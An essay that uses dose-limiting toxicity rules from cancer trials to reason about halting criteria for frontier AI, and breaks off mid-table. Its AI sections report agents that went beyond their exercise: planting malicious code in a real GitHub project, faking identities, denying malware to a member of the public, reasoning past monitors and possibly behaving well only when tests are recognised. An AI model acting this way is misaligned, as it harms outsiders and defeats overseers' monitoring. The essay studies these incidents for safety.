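# What counts as a dose-limiting toxicity for a scaled-up AI system

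## What is a dose-limiting toxicity, and how does it stop a trial?

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a harmful event in a drug trial that meets criteria in the trial's written plan, the protocol, and so counts against raising the dose. Before they treat the first patient, investigators decide on these criteria and on what happens if an event meets them.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of decision each time they make a system more capable, which is whether to go on, hold, or step back. Their warning signs vary in severity, people dispute them, and some are discovered late. Whether criteria set in advance could govern that decision depends on how the clinical criteria work, including where they work badly.

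### Small groups and rising doses

A phase I trial is the first use of a new drug or drug combination in people. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the usual cancer version as a small study with no comparison group, in patients whose cancers have progressed despite standard treatment. Its main purpose is to find a dose for the larger phase II trials, which test whether the drug works.

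The investigators pick a starting dose that animal studies suggest is safe and give it to a few patients, called a cohort. If the cohort tolerates it, a new cohort gets a higher dose. The percentage increase usually shrinks with each step. The first step may double the dose, and the next ones add 67%, 50%, 40% and then about a third. On that schedule, a drug that starts at 100 mg goes to 200 mg, then to roughly 330, 500 and 700 mg.

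Investigators raise the dose because the method was developed for classical chemotherapy, for which doctors assumed that benefit and harm both rise with the dose. A patient on a very low dose therefore has little hope of benefiting from the trial. Investigators are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the rate of DLTs stays within the trial's limit, typically between 20% and 33% of patients. In Europe and Japan, the term instead means the lowest dose at which a third or more of patients have a DLT. Le Tourneau and colleagues call this a misnomer, since patients do not tolerate that dose. The difference is mostly in the labels, because European investigators then recommend the dose one level down.

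Dose escalation doesn't always end because of toxicity. Le Tourneau and colleagues listed the first trials of 25 cancer drugs that later won approval in the United States. Toxicity ended the escalation for all 14 conventional chemotherapy drugs. Among the 11 drugs aimed at specific molecules in the tumour, five trials stopped for another reason, usually how the body absorbed and cleared the drug. The imatinib trial tested 14 dose levels in 83 patients before it ended for this reason.

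### From an adverse event to a grade

An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. An abnormal blood test counts even if the patient feels nothing, and so does a broken wrist from a fall on the ice. To compare such different events, cancer researchers use a shared scale. The US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) defines the grades for each type of event. The first version dates from 1982, according to the institute's page *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*. The scale has five grades, shown here for anaemia.

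| Grade | General meaning | Anaemia (haemoglobin, grams per decilitre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild; no treatment needed | Below normal, down to 10.0 |
| 2 | Moderate; minor treatment, or difficulty with tasks such as shopping and cooking | Below 10.0, down to 8.0 |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; hospital care, or difficulty with washing, dressing or eating | Below 8.0, or the patient needs a transfusion |
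| 4 | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed |
| 5 | Death | Death |

A blood test can determine most of the lower grades of anaemia, but grade 4 depends on a clinician's judgement of the consequences. For many other events, every grade depends on such a judgement. Lymph node pain, for example, has no grade 4. It is grade 1 if it is mild and grade 3 if it is severe or keeps patients from looking after themselves.

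### The six parts of a definition

The people who write the protocol must decide which grades of which events count as dose-limiting, since a grade alone does not stop a trial. *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer* (Stringer-Reasor, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a Chicago-area trial that added mifepristone, a hormone-blocking drug, to two chemotherapy drugs in 31 women. To count as a DLT, an event had to be a "grade 3 or higher toxicity occurring during cycle 1" (a cycle was 21 days), be "at least possibly related to study drugs", and last more than 72 hours.

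One exception was grade 4 neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which did not count as a DLT if it lasted fewer than five days without drug support and without fever or infection. Grade 3 anaemia, a grade 3 shortage of platelets without bleeding, and grade 3 vomiting or rash that subsided within three days did not count either. Toxicity did count if it forced the doctors to cut, skip or delay a dose early in treatment.

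A definition like this needs six things to work. The first is a list of events, which matters as much as the grades. In template wording from Case Western Reserve University's *Dose Limiting Toxicities (DLT)* (2018), a grade 4 fall in neutrophils, haemoglobin or platelets is dose-limiting, but investigators only record a grade 4 fall in lymphocytes, another kind of white blood cell.

The definition also needs a severity threshold. The traditional one, as Postel-Vinay (2015) describes it in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity*, includes everything of grade 3 or higher except hair loss and neutropenia without fever, though specialists disagree about whether that threshold is right. Duration usually matters too. The National Cancer Institute's *ETCTN Protocol Template*, a model plan for early cancer trials, calls for the type, grade and duration of each dose-limiting event. *SPIRIT-DEFINE explanation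 and elaboration* (Ursino, Villacampa and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing such protocols, reproduces the definition from a trial in which a grade 3 event that didn't involve the blood had to last more than seven days. Five days of grade 3 vomiting would be a DLT in the Chicago trial, but in the other trial it would count only if it also interfered with a scheduled dose.

Attribution is the judgement that the drug caused the event. Patients with advanced cancer fall ill for many reasons, and "possibly related" is a low standard, so doubtful cases tend to count. Stringer-Reasor and colleagues concede that the two chemotherapy drugs alone could have caused the blood-count DLTs in their trial. The events still counted because the trial's definition covered all the study drugs together.

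The DLT window is the period after first treatment in which an event can count as a DLT. Here it is the 21 days of the first cycle, and in the trial that Ursino and colleagues reproduce it is 28 days. Harm that appears later does not count, which is a serious weakness for drugs that patients take for months.

A trial's investigators and sponsor define dose-limiting toxicity in the protocol, which they can amend after ethics boards approve it. The Chicago trial is a slightly awkward example of such a change. According to its abstract, the investigators removed blood-count events from the definition after the first dose level, yet in the results section they still describe neutropenia at later levels as dose-limiting.

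Finally, someone has to decide whether a particular event meets the criteria, which is called adjudication. Definitions often don't specify who does this. The Chicago definition, for example, covers toxicity "considered" to be related to the drugs, without identifying who makes that judgement. In practice, the treating doctor usually judges first, and a committee may review the decision. In training slides from the Forum for Collaborative Research, a safety review committee oversees each increase in dose. Such committees commonly include the trial's own investigators and representatives of the sponsor.

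### The 3+3 design

With a definition in hand, the investigators need a rule that turns DLTs into decisions. The most common one is the 3+3 design, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to the proceedings of a course held in Brussels in May 1972. It works like this:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose and wait until the DLT window closes.
2. If none of the three has a DLT, move up to the next dose with three new patients.
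3. If one of the three has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up only if none of these three has a DLT.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, whether among the first three or among all six, stop escalating.

The recommended dose is then normally the next one down. The National Cancer Institute template requires at least six patients to have received a dose before it is recommended, so investigators often return to the lower dose and treat three more patients. If two DLTs occur among six patients, the Forum's slides treat the current dose as the maximum tolerated dose, whereas the institute's template would move the trial down a level.

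One DLT therefore never stops the escalation by itself. The investigators test the same dose in more patients, and a second DLT at that dose stops the escalation. The trial and the patient's treatment can still continue. In the Chicago trial, two of the first four patients had DLTs. The investigators had planned to double the mifepristone from 300 to 600 mg, but they never did. They cut gemcitabine, one of the chemotherapy drugs, from 1,000 mg per square metre of body surface to 800, then 600, then 400. After that they added a drug that stimulates white-cell production, tried 800 and 600 again, and settled on 600. One of the two patients whose DLTs had led to the cuts stayed in the trial on a reduced dose for six cycles.

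How good is the rule at telling a safe dose from a dangerous one? Suppose that each patient at a given dose has the same chance p of a DLT, independently of the others. Escalation can happen in two ways. All three patients in the first cohort may escape a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³. Or exactly one of the three may have a DLT, with probability 3p(1 − p)², after which all three of the additional patients must escape, with probability (1 − p)³. Multiplying the two factors of the longer route gives 3p(1 − p)⁵, and so

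chance of escalating = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| True DLT rate (p) | No DLT in the first three | One DLT, then none in the next three | Chance of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | about 91% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | about 71% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 9.3% | about 31% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 1.8% | about 8% |

Stringer-Reasor and colleagues give the same 91% and 8% chances of escalating for true DLT rates of 10% and 60%. The design is less reliable between those rates. Nearly a third of trials would escalate past a dose that causes DLTs in 40% of patients, and more than a quarter would stop at a dose that causes them in only 20%. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, a paper on a web tool for such calculations, find that escalating and stopping are equally likely at a true rate of 29.7%, somewhat below the 33% that many people assume the design aims for.

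Results from three or six patients give only a rough estimate of a dose's true DLT rate. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64% after one DLT in six patients, and from 0 to 71% after none in three. They also consider a drug with four dose levels whose true DLT rates are 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. The 33% dose best matches a one-third limit, but half of all trials would settle on the 10% dose. Applying the formula at each level in turn gives a 38% chance that the trial reaches the 60% dose. So although the design is usually too cautious in its recommendation, it will quite often expose a few patients to a dose that harms most of them.

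### What the yes-or-no rule buys, and what it discards

Doctors record harm on a five-point scale, but the design uses only whether a DLT occurred. This simplification lets an outsider with the protocol and an agreed list of DLTs check whether the investigators should have escalated the dose, regardless of anyone's enthusiasm for the drug. Grading harms and attributing them to the drug still takes judgement, but those judgements have to be recorded. The simplification also makes it possible to calculate the rule's error rates before anyone takes the drug. Many trial teams don't report this information. Fewer than 40% of the protocols in a review cited by Ursino and colleagues reported how their design could be expected to perform.

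Recording only whether each patient had a DLT discards everything else the doctors wrote down. In a 3+3 design, three patients with miserable grade 2 symptoms count the same as three who felt fine, and a death counts the same as a stubborn grade 3 rash, although a protocol can add separate rules for deaths. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (Lee, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of the lung-cancer drug erlotinib, combined with chemotherapy, in which 19 of 20 patients had side effects from the treatment. Only three had DLTs, all at the fourth dose level, and the investigators recommended the third. Yet even at the second level, two of the six patients had to stop treatment because of toxicity in cycles too late to count towards DLTs.

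The rule also leaves out benefit, because a count of DLTs cannot show whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms. In the Chicago trial, tumours shrank or disappeared in three of the four women at the first dose level, and one of them, who had a DLT, was still free of disease more than five years later. No tumour responded at the gemcitabine dose the trial recommended. The numbers are tiny, and the higher first dose may well have been too dangerous for most patients.

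Statisticians have designs that keep more of the information. Lee and colleagues propose two limits at once, for example at most a 25% chance of a DLT and at most a 50% chance of any toxicity of grade 2 or above, with a statistical model that also uses data from patients still under observation. With this design, a doctor can no longer check the decision simply by counting DLTs. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that model-based designs need new computations after each patient or cohort and a statistician to run them. They also found that few phase I trials had adopted the newer designs.

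### Terms from AI development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer produces it in a training run, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. During the run, software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Part of the run is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

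An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from real systems. An unauthorised action is anything an agent does outside the task, systems or permissions its operators gave it.

No single quantity in AI corresponds to a drug's dose in milligrams. A developer can increase the computing power behind a model, the amount of reinforcement learning, the tools it can reach or the number of people who use it, and any of these may increase the danger. Several large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that specify which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards or halts. These frameworks typically contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (in hacking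 or biological weapons, for example) at which stronger safeguards are required. The counterpart of a DLT definition would be a halting criterion, which describes in advance an event that stops further training, scaling or release.

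## What kind of AI event could do the same job?

A halting criterion has to describe an event, and four kinds seem plausible. The model could cross a capability threshold. It could take an unauthorised or deceptive action. A safeguard could fail, or the developer could lose the ability to monitor the model. Finally, the model could harm people outside the company.

### What a DLT takes for granted

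Stopping a trial because of DLTs only makes sense if four things are true. Doctors must know roughly what kinds of harm to look for, so that they can list them in the protocol. They must be able to observe the harm, usually with an examination or a blood test. The patient must normally survive the harm, and the trial always must, because a warning is only useful if investigators have time to act on it. And harm must become more likely as the dose rises. Otherwise two DLTs at one dose would be no reason to expect more at the next, and stepping down a level wouldn't help.

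Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why drug regulators can usually measure harm. They discuss approval regulation, in which an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. A drug is a molecule that stays the same from one patient to the next, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. The list of things that could go wrong is infinite in theory but manageable in practice. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for so long, for example, that they have standard measurements and probability models for it. Companies also find it hard to test a drug in secret because they have to register it first.

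Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell find no clear metric for the risk of a general-purpose system, and no fixed product to measure. A little further training, or new software that connects a model to tools, can change what the model does, so results from one version may not apply to another. Experts can describe some harmful events but have no basis for estimating their probability. There may also be harms that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is poor at finding these because testers mostly try what they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of banks before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

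A failed drug also does little damage sitting on a shelf, whereas someone can steal or copy a model that its developer never released. Outsiders see much less of an AI company's testing than the FDA sees of a drug trial, though the FDA's view has gaps too. Companies had promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 of them.

Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that AI can never meet the conditions, and their paper is two years old. More recent work suggests slow progress. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods. They note that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, but AI developers can't yet do this for systems that work in open-ended settings. However, a halting criterion needs only one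 kind of event that people can recognise and that tends to come before something worse, not a complete list of failures.

### Is a capability a toxicity?

Capability thresholds are the obvious candidate because developers already use them in their frontier safety frameworks. Developers can also test for a known capability before anyone is hurt, and capabilities generally grow with scale.

The problem with counting the capability as a toxicity is that the developer wants it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that selected companies could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic restricted access to the model because attackers could use the same skill to exploit those weaknesses. Counting this skill as a toxicity would be like counting tumour shrinkage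 as one in a chemotherapy trial, which would then stop as soon as the drug began to work. Benefit and harm may rise together in such a trial, but doctors measure them separately, benefit by the size of the tumour and harm by blood counts and symptoms.

Some harms are too serious to wait for. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it seems right that its developer should stop without waiting for an attack. But such a capability is more like the concentration of a drug in the blood, which can be high without the patient being harmed, than like a toxicity. Investigators could reasonably set a ceiling on the concentration if animal studies had linked higher levels to harm, and those studies would justify the ceiling. Similarly, a capability threshold needs a separate argument about what people, or the model itself, would do with the ability, because crossing the threshold does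 not show that anything has gone wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. AISI calls the second "a significantly harder scientific problem". Toxicity corresponds to the misbehaviour that alignment evaluations test for.

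### Unauthorised and deceptive actions

An unauthorised action resembles a toxicity more closely. It is an unwanted effect of a system doing what its developer built it to do, it happens at a particular time, and people can count it. The best-documented case so far is in AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. AISI had set agents an exercise in hacking a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. An agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 instead targeted a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

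The project was unrelated to the exercise. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, which is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. Willison (2026), a blogger who went through AISI's technical report, recounts that when a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned to delay a supporting comment from a second fake account so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The maintainer refused the code.

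AISI did not instruct the agent to deceive anyone, and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The deception was unwanted and unnecessary for the exercise, which is much of what people mean when they call a drug's effect toxic.

Judged against the four conditions, this type of event is now known in kind, since anyone can write "attempts to run code on the systems of people outside the task" into a plan. It is observable, though not always promptly. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when a general alarm picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The episode was also survivable.

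It is less clear whether such actions become more likely at higher "doses". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), using 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model generated the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

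| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The rates for OpenAI's models look like a textbook dose-response curve, but GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The rate also rises from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have had a higher rate. Järviniemi and colleagues partly explain the rise. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and more capable models can get past more of these obstacles.

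Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 break the pattern, because they almost never attacked. Better training may explain this, or the models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, and the researchers can't tell which. If training explains it, developers can lower the rate of unauthorised actions even as capability, the "dose", keeps rising. The Chicago investigators did something similar when they added a supporting drug and returned to a dose they had abandoned. So developers would halt after an unauthorised action, fix the problem and test again, but they need not cap capability permanently.

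### When safeguards or monitoring fail

Developers surround their models with sandboxes, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitors that read what agents write. Any of these can fail without the model doing anything new. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases the company found in which its models had gained access to outsiders' real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

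An error like that is a fault in the set-up, much as a broken blood analyser is a fault in the laboratory. No trial would call the broken analyser a DLT, but investigators shouldn't raise the dose until someone repairs it, because without readings they can't know whether the patients' blood counts are normal. Similarly, when developers can't monitor a model, a lack of recorded incidents no longer means much. The plan should therefore make working monitoring a condition for continuing, separate from any count of bad events.

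Scaling up could make monitoring harder. Järviniemi and colleagues report evidence of "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, meaning reasoning that reaches whichever conclusion lets the task continue. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the GitHub project's maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. To a monitor that reads this reasoning, the task looks like a harmless exercise. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason.

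Asking the model directly would not have solved the problem. In another experiment, the researchers restarted the agent shortly before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in three of 25.

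### Waiting for harm

Harm to outsiders is the most literal counterpart of toxicity, but it is the least useful first warning because it depends partly on how careful those outsiders are. AISI found no evidence that its incident had harmed anyone, but it calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases. One member of the public was suspicious of the malicious code and opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose, which the agent could then briefly access. If that person had opened the code on an ordinary laptop, the result could have been much worse, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same.

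Unlike patients in a trial, who agree to take part and have some hope of benefit, the GitHub maintainer had not agreed to anything and had nothing to gain. This affects how many bad events a criterion should allow. The usual limit of 20% to 33% in cancer trials reflects how sick the patients are and how few alternatives they have. There is no reason to think the same limit would be acceptable for attacks on people who never volunteered.

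Actual harm still has to count. A halting criterion could have a separate rule for serious harm to outsiders, as some trial protocols do for deaths. This rule would be a backstop in case the earlier warnings failed.

### Runs are not patients

A developer that chooses unauthorised action as its event must also decide what to count the events against. Clinical trials use patients, who are separate people with different bodies. For AI agents, the usual choice is runs, meaning separate attempts at a task. AISI's figures show how much this choice matters. AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the tenth was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

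If each run has probability p of an unauthorised action, the chance of seeing none in three independent runs is (1 − p)³, the same formula as for a cohort of three patients. With p = 10/122, or about 8.2%, that chance is 0.918³, which is about 77%.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | Chance that three independent runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 49% |
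| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 92% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | – |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 77% |

A cohort of three would therefore miss the problem about three times in four at the overall rate, and about half the time at the Mythos 5 rate. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, testers would need about 36 runs at the overall rate or 13 at the Mythos 5 rate. Even after a case, the 3+3 design would usually let them continue. At a rate of 8.2%, the overall chance of escalating is 93%. This suits drug trials, because investigators would consider a drug that caused DLTs in 8% of patients well tolerated.

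These calculations assume that runs are independent, and there are several reasons to doubt it. All runs of one model use the same weights, the numbers set in training, and differ only in the task, the instructions, the computing environment and some built-in randomness. In this respect, 43 runs of Mythos 5 are more like 43 observations of one patient than single observations of 43 patients.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its rules. AISI says that the 19 actions weren't separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

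Replays show that a run's history can largely determine what happens next. Anthropic restarted the agent repeatedly from one point in the transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Testers who ran a hundred replays would learn a lot about what agents do from that point but very little about how often they reach it.

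The 77% chance of seeing no event in three runs assumes that the runs are independent. If runs tend to go the same way, that chance is higher for the same average rate. In the extreme case, where all three always have the same outcome, it is 1 − p, or 92%. Dependence also reduces the amount of information in a large sample. A standard correction divides the number of runs n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two runs. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the 43 runs of Mythos 5 carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

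The choice of denominator can change the result even more. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which its models might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, and the total rose to four, or one in 120 million. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such an incident was much less likely, or impossible, not because the models had become safer. The denominator could also be the number of outsiders, since one agent can approach many people in a single run, but nobody enrols them or knows in advance how many there will be.

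AISI's 8% also comes from unusual conditions. AISI designed the exercise to compare two simulated networks, not to measure misbehaviour. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no monitor watched the runs as they happened. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given this set-up. AISI accepts that its choices contributed, but points out that some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. The result is good evidence that this behaviour can happen, but not of how often ordinary users would encounter it, and AISI doesn't claim otherwise.

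Testers can do as many runs as they like, which is a big advantage over testing on patients, so a developer has no practical reason to stop at three or six runs. Järviniemi and colleagues measured the 60% rate for Mythos 5 on 500 runs, whereas the Chicago trial enrolled 31 women.

### Will there be a warning at all?

More runs help only if dangerous systems show warning signs in tests, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether they will. Optimists expect the signs to appear while the danger is still survivable, and the incidents of 2026 are good evidence for that view. Agents attacked real targets during tests, mostly failed, and left detailed records of what they had done. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example yet of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. The Institute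 for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts the AISI case among a series of such signs. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, it finds the same pattern of a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

The signs weren't confined to one model or company either. In the simulated exercises, six of eight models from two developers tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. And when Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, it found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about, which counts against the idea that many more were hidden. (It used Claude, its own model, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so this is not fully independent evidence.)

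One reason for pessimism is that we only know about the incidents someone discovered. One of Anthropic's four incidents dated from January 2026, and the company's first search missed it. A more fundamental reason is that a sufficiently capable system with aims its developer didn't share would have a reason to behave well until misbehaving was likely to succeed. Greater capability would then produce fewer warnings, and the first visible event could be the serious one. Carpenter and Ezell mention a version of this concern, that training may teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Drugs don't have this problem, because a drug damages the liver at the same rate whether or not anyone orders a blood test.

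Tests that find nothing can't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case. Optimists would expect this result because they think the models have no tendency to sabotage, and pessimists would expect it because they think a model with that tendency would hide it. The near-zero rates for Anthropic's newest models are ambiguous in the same way.

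How useful incidents with the agents of 2026 are as warnings depends largely on whether those agents are early versions of the system the pessimists fear. The Mythos 5 agent lied to strangers to finish a task AISI had given it, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its "motivations" were probably about completing tasks, though they consider this hard to establish. If the main danger is agents that pursue their assignments too ruthlessly, such incidents are the kind of early sign a halting criterion needs. We can learn much less from them about a system that conceals aims of its own, because concealment would remove the evidence.

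In its October summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The same caution should apply to halting criteria. An unauthorised action is a good reason to stop under either view, but clean tests justify continuing only if the developer can also show that the model would have struggled to recognise the tests or hide what it did.

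## How severe must a warning sign be to count?

Developers who want to count unauthorised actions need a severity threshold, because these actions range from opening a file outside the agent's task folder to planting malicious code in a stranger's software. Few people would halt a training run over the file. Cancer researchers have long disagreed about their own threshold. A symposium in Amsterdam recommended in 1996 that they try to standardise the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, and fifteen years later they had not done so.

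### Where doctors draw the line

*Definition of dose-limiting toxicity in phase I cancer clinical trials* (Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues, 2011) reviewed how 155 phase I trials of 111 targeted drugs defined DLTs. Targeted drugs act on specific molecules instead of killing all fast-dividing cells. Severity was the usual test, and most trials measured it with CTCAE grades, but the grade required for a given toxicity varied widely. Only 13% of trials specified a minimum duration for toxicities outside the blood, and 12% considered whether the harm was reversible. A treatment delay counted as a DLT in 19% of trials, and a cut in the amount of drug the patient received counted in 8%.

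Some of this variation makes sense. Trials often set the threshold at a lower grade when patients took the drug continuously or nearly so, presumably because a patient who takes a pill every day gets no break from its side effects. The reviewers chose not to recommend one standard definition. They asked investigators to state the severity threshold both in absolute terms and relative to the patient's condition at the start, and to add duration and reversibility where these matter.

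A written threshold limits investigators' discretion, but in some trials they still departed from their own definitions. In 28 of the 155 trials, they counted toxicities outside the original definition as DLTs, and in 13 they left out toxicities that the definition included.

Thresholds can differ widely between protocols. In *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children*, investigators testing the drug in children with brain tumours first counted every drug-related toxicity of grade 3 or 4 outside the blood as dose-limiting. They later exempted rash, diarrhoea, infection, fever and sensitivity to light if treatment brought these down to grade 2 within seven days, because the manufacturer's other trials had shown that doctors could manage them. A prostate cancer trial, *Quick efficacy seeking trial (QuEST1)*, exempts grade 3 diarrhoea only if it lasts 48 hours or less. The limit was 72 hours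 in the Chicago trial that Stringer-Reasor and colleagues report.

So grade 3 diarrhoea that lasts four days is a DLT in the Chicago trial but not in the children's trial. It is also a DLT in QuEST1, unless doctors already know that one of the study drugs causes it. If it lasts 60 hours, only QuEST1 might count it.

### Moderate harm that lasts

The vemurafenib trial also counted grade 2 events that lasted more than seven days and were serious or unpleasant enough to justify interrupting treatment or reducing the dose. Two weeks of grade 2 diarrhoea could therefore count, while five days of grade 3 diarrhoea might not.

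A grade 2 event can make shopping and cooking difficult, which is a nuisance if it lasts a few days. But patients often take targeted drugs for months, and one who feels like that for half a year may be worse off than one who spends two days in hospital and recovers. Patients with lasting symptoms may also skip doses or stop taking the drug, and then the "tolerated" dose isn't the one they actually take.

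Postel-Vinay, Collette and Paoletti (2014), in *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities*, measured how much the usual definitions miss. They pooled 54 trials of targeted drugs with 2,084 patients. In the first cycle, 15% of the patients (about 310) received less than three-quarters of the intended dose, but only 9.1% of those patients (fewer than 30) had a DLT under their trial's protocol. Some of the shortfalls may not have been due to side effects, but the gap is large. In a smaller set of trials, *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* found 37 events that made doctors interrupt treatment or change the dose, of which 17 were DLTs.

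In *Defining dose-limiting toxicity for phase 1 trials of molecularly targeted agents*, Paoletti, Le Tourneau and colleagues (2014) surveyed investigators who had published phase I trials. Of the 65 who completed the questionnaire, 70% thought moderate toxicity was relevant to the definition, but they disagreed about which grade 1 and grade 2 effects to include. They agreed much more about a practical consequence of toxicity, and 92% would count a dose change that left the patient with 70% of the planned amount.

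Patients might choose yet another threshold. In *Health-related quality of life as an endpoint in oncology phase I trials* (2019), Fiteni, Le Ray and colleagues searched 1,333 phase I reports and found 15 trials that measured patients' quality of life, none of which used the results to choose the dose.

### Scores instead of a threshold

Statisticians have proposed replacing the yes-or-no DLT with a number that reflects every grade. Yuan, Chappell and Bailey (2007), in *The Continual Reassessment Method for Multiple Toxicity Grades*, argue that a single cutoff may work badly for long-lasting toxicities and for severe ones that may be irreversible, such as damage to the kidneys, liver or nerves. They convert each grade into a score and look for the dose with an acceptable average score.

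The simplest version for patients with several side effects is the toxicity burden score, which Lee, Hershman and colleagues (2011), in *Toxicity burden score*, define as a weighted sum:

toxicity burden score = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the weight for one of the patient's toxic effects at the grade it reached. The weights come from a statistical analysis of past trials. For the cancer drug bortezomib, grade 2 nerve damage had a weight of 0.64 and a grade 3 shortage of platelets had a weight of 0.40. A moderate event of one type therefore counts as worse than a severe event of another, which a rule based on grade alone cannot express.

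Suppose one patient has three different grade 2 effects and another has a single grade 3 effect. For simplicity, let every grade 2 effect weigh 0.5 and every grade 3 effect weigh 1. (These values fit an example in a later paper, *The Continual Reassessment Method for Multiple Toxicity Grades: A Bayesian Model Selection Approach*, in which a target score of 0.47 corresponds to a DLT rate of 33%.) Which patient scores higher then depends on how the statistician combines the weights.

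| Rule | Three grade 2 effects | One grade 3 effect | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLT at grade 3 or above | 0 | 1 | Grade 3 patient |
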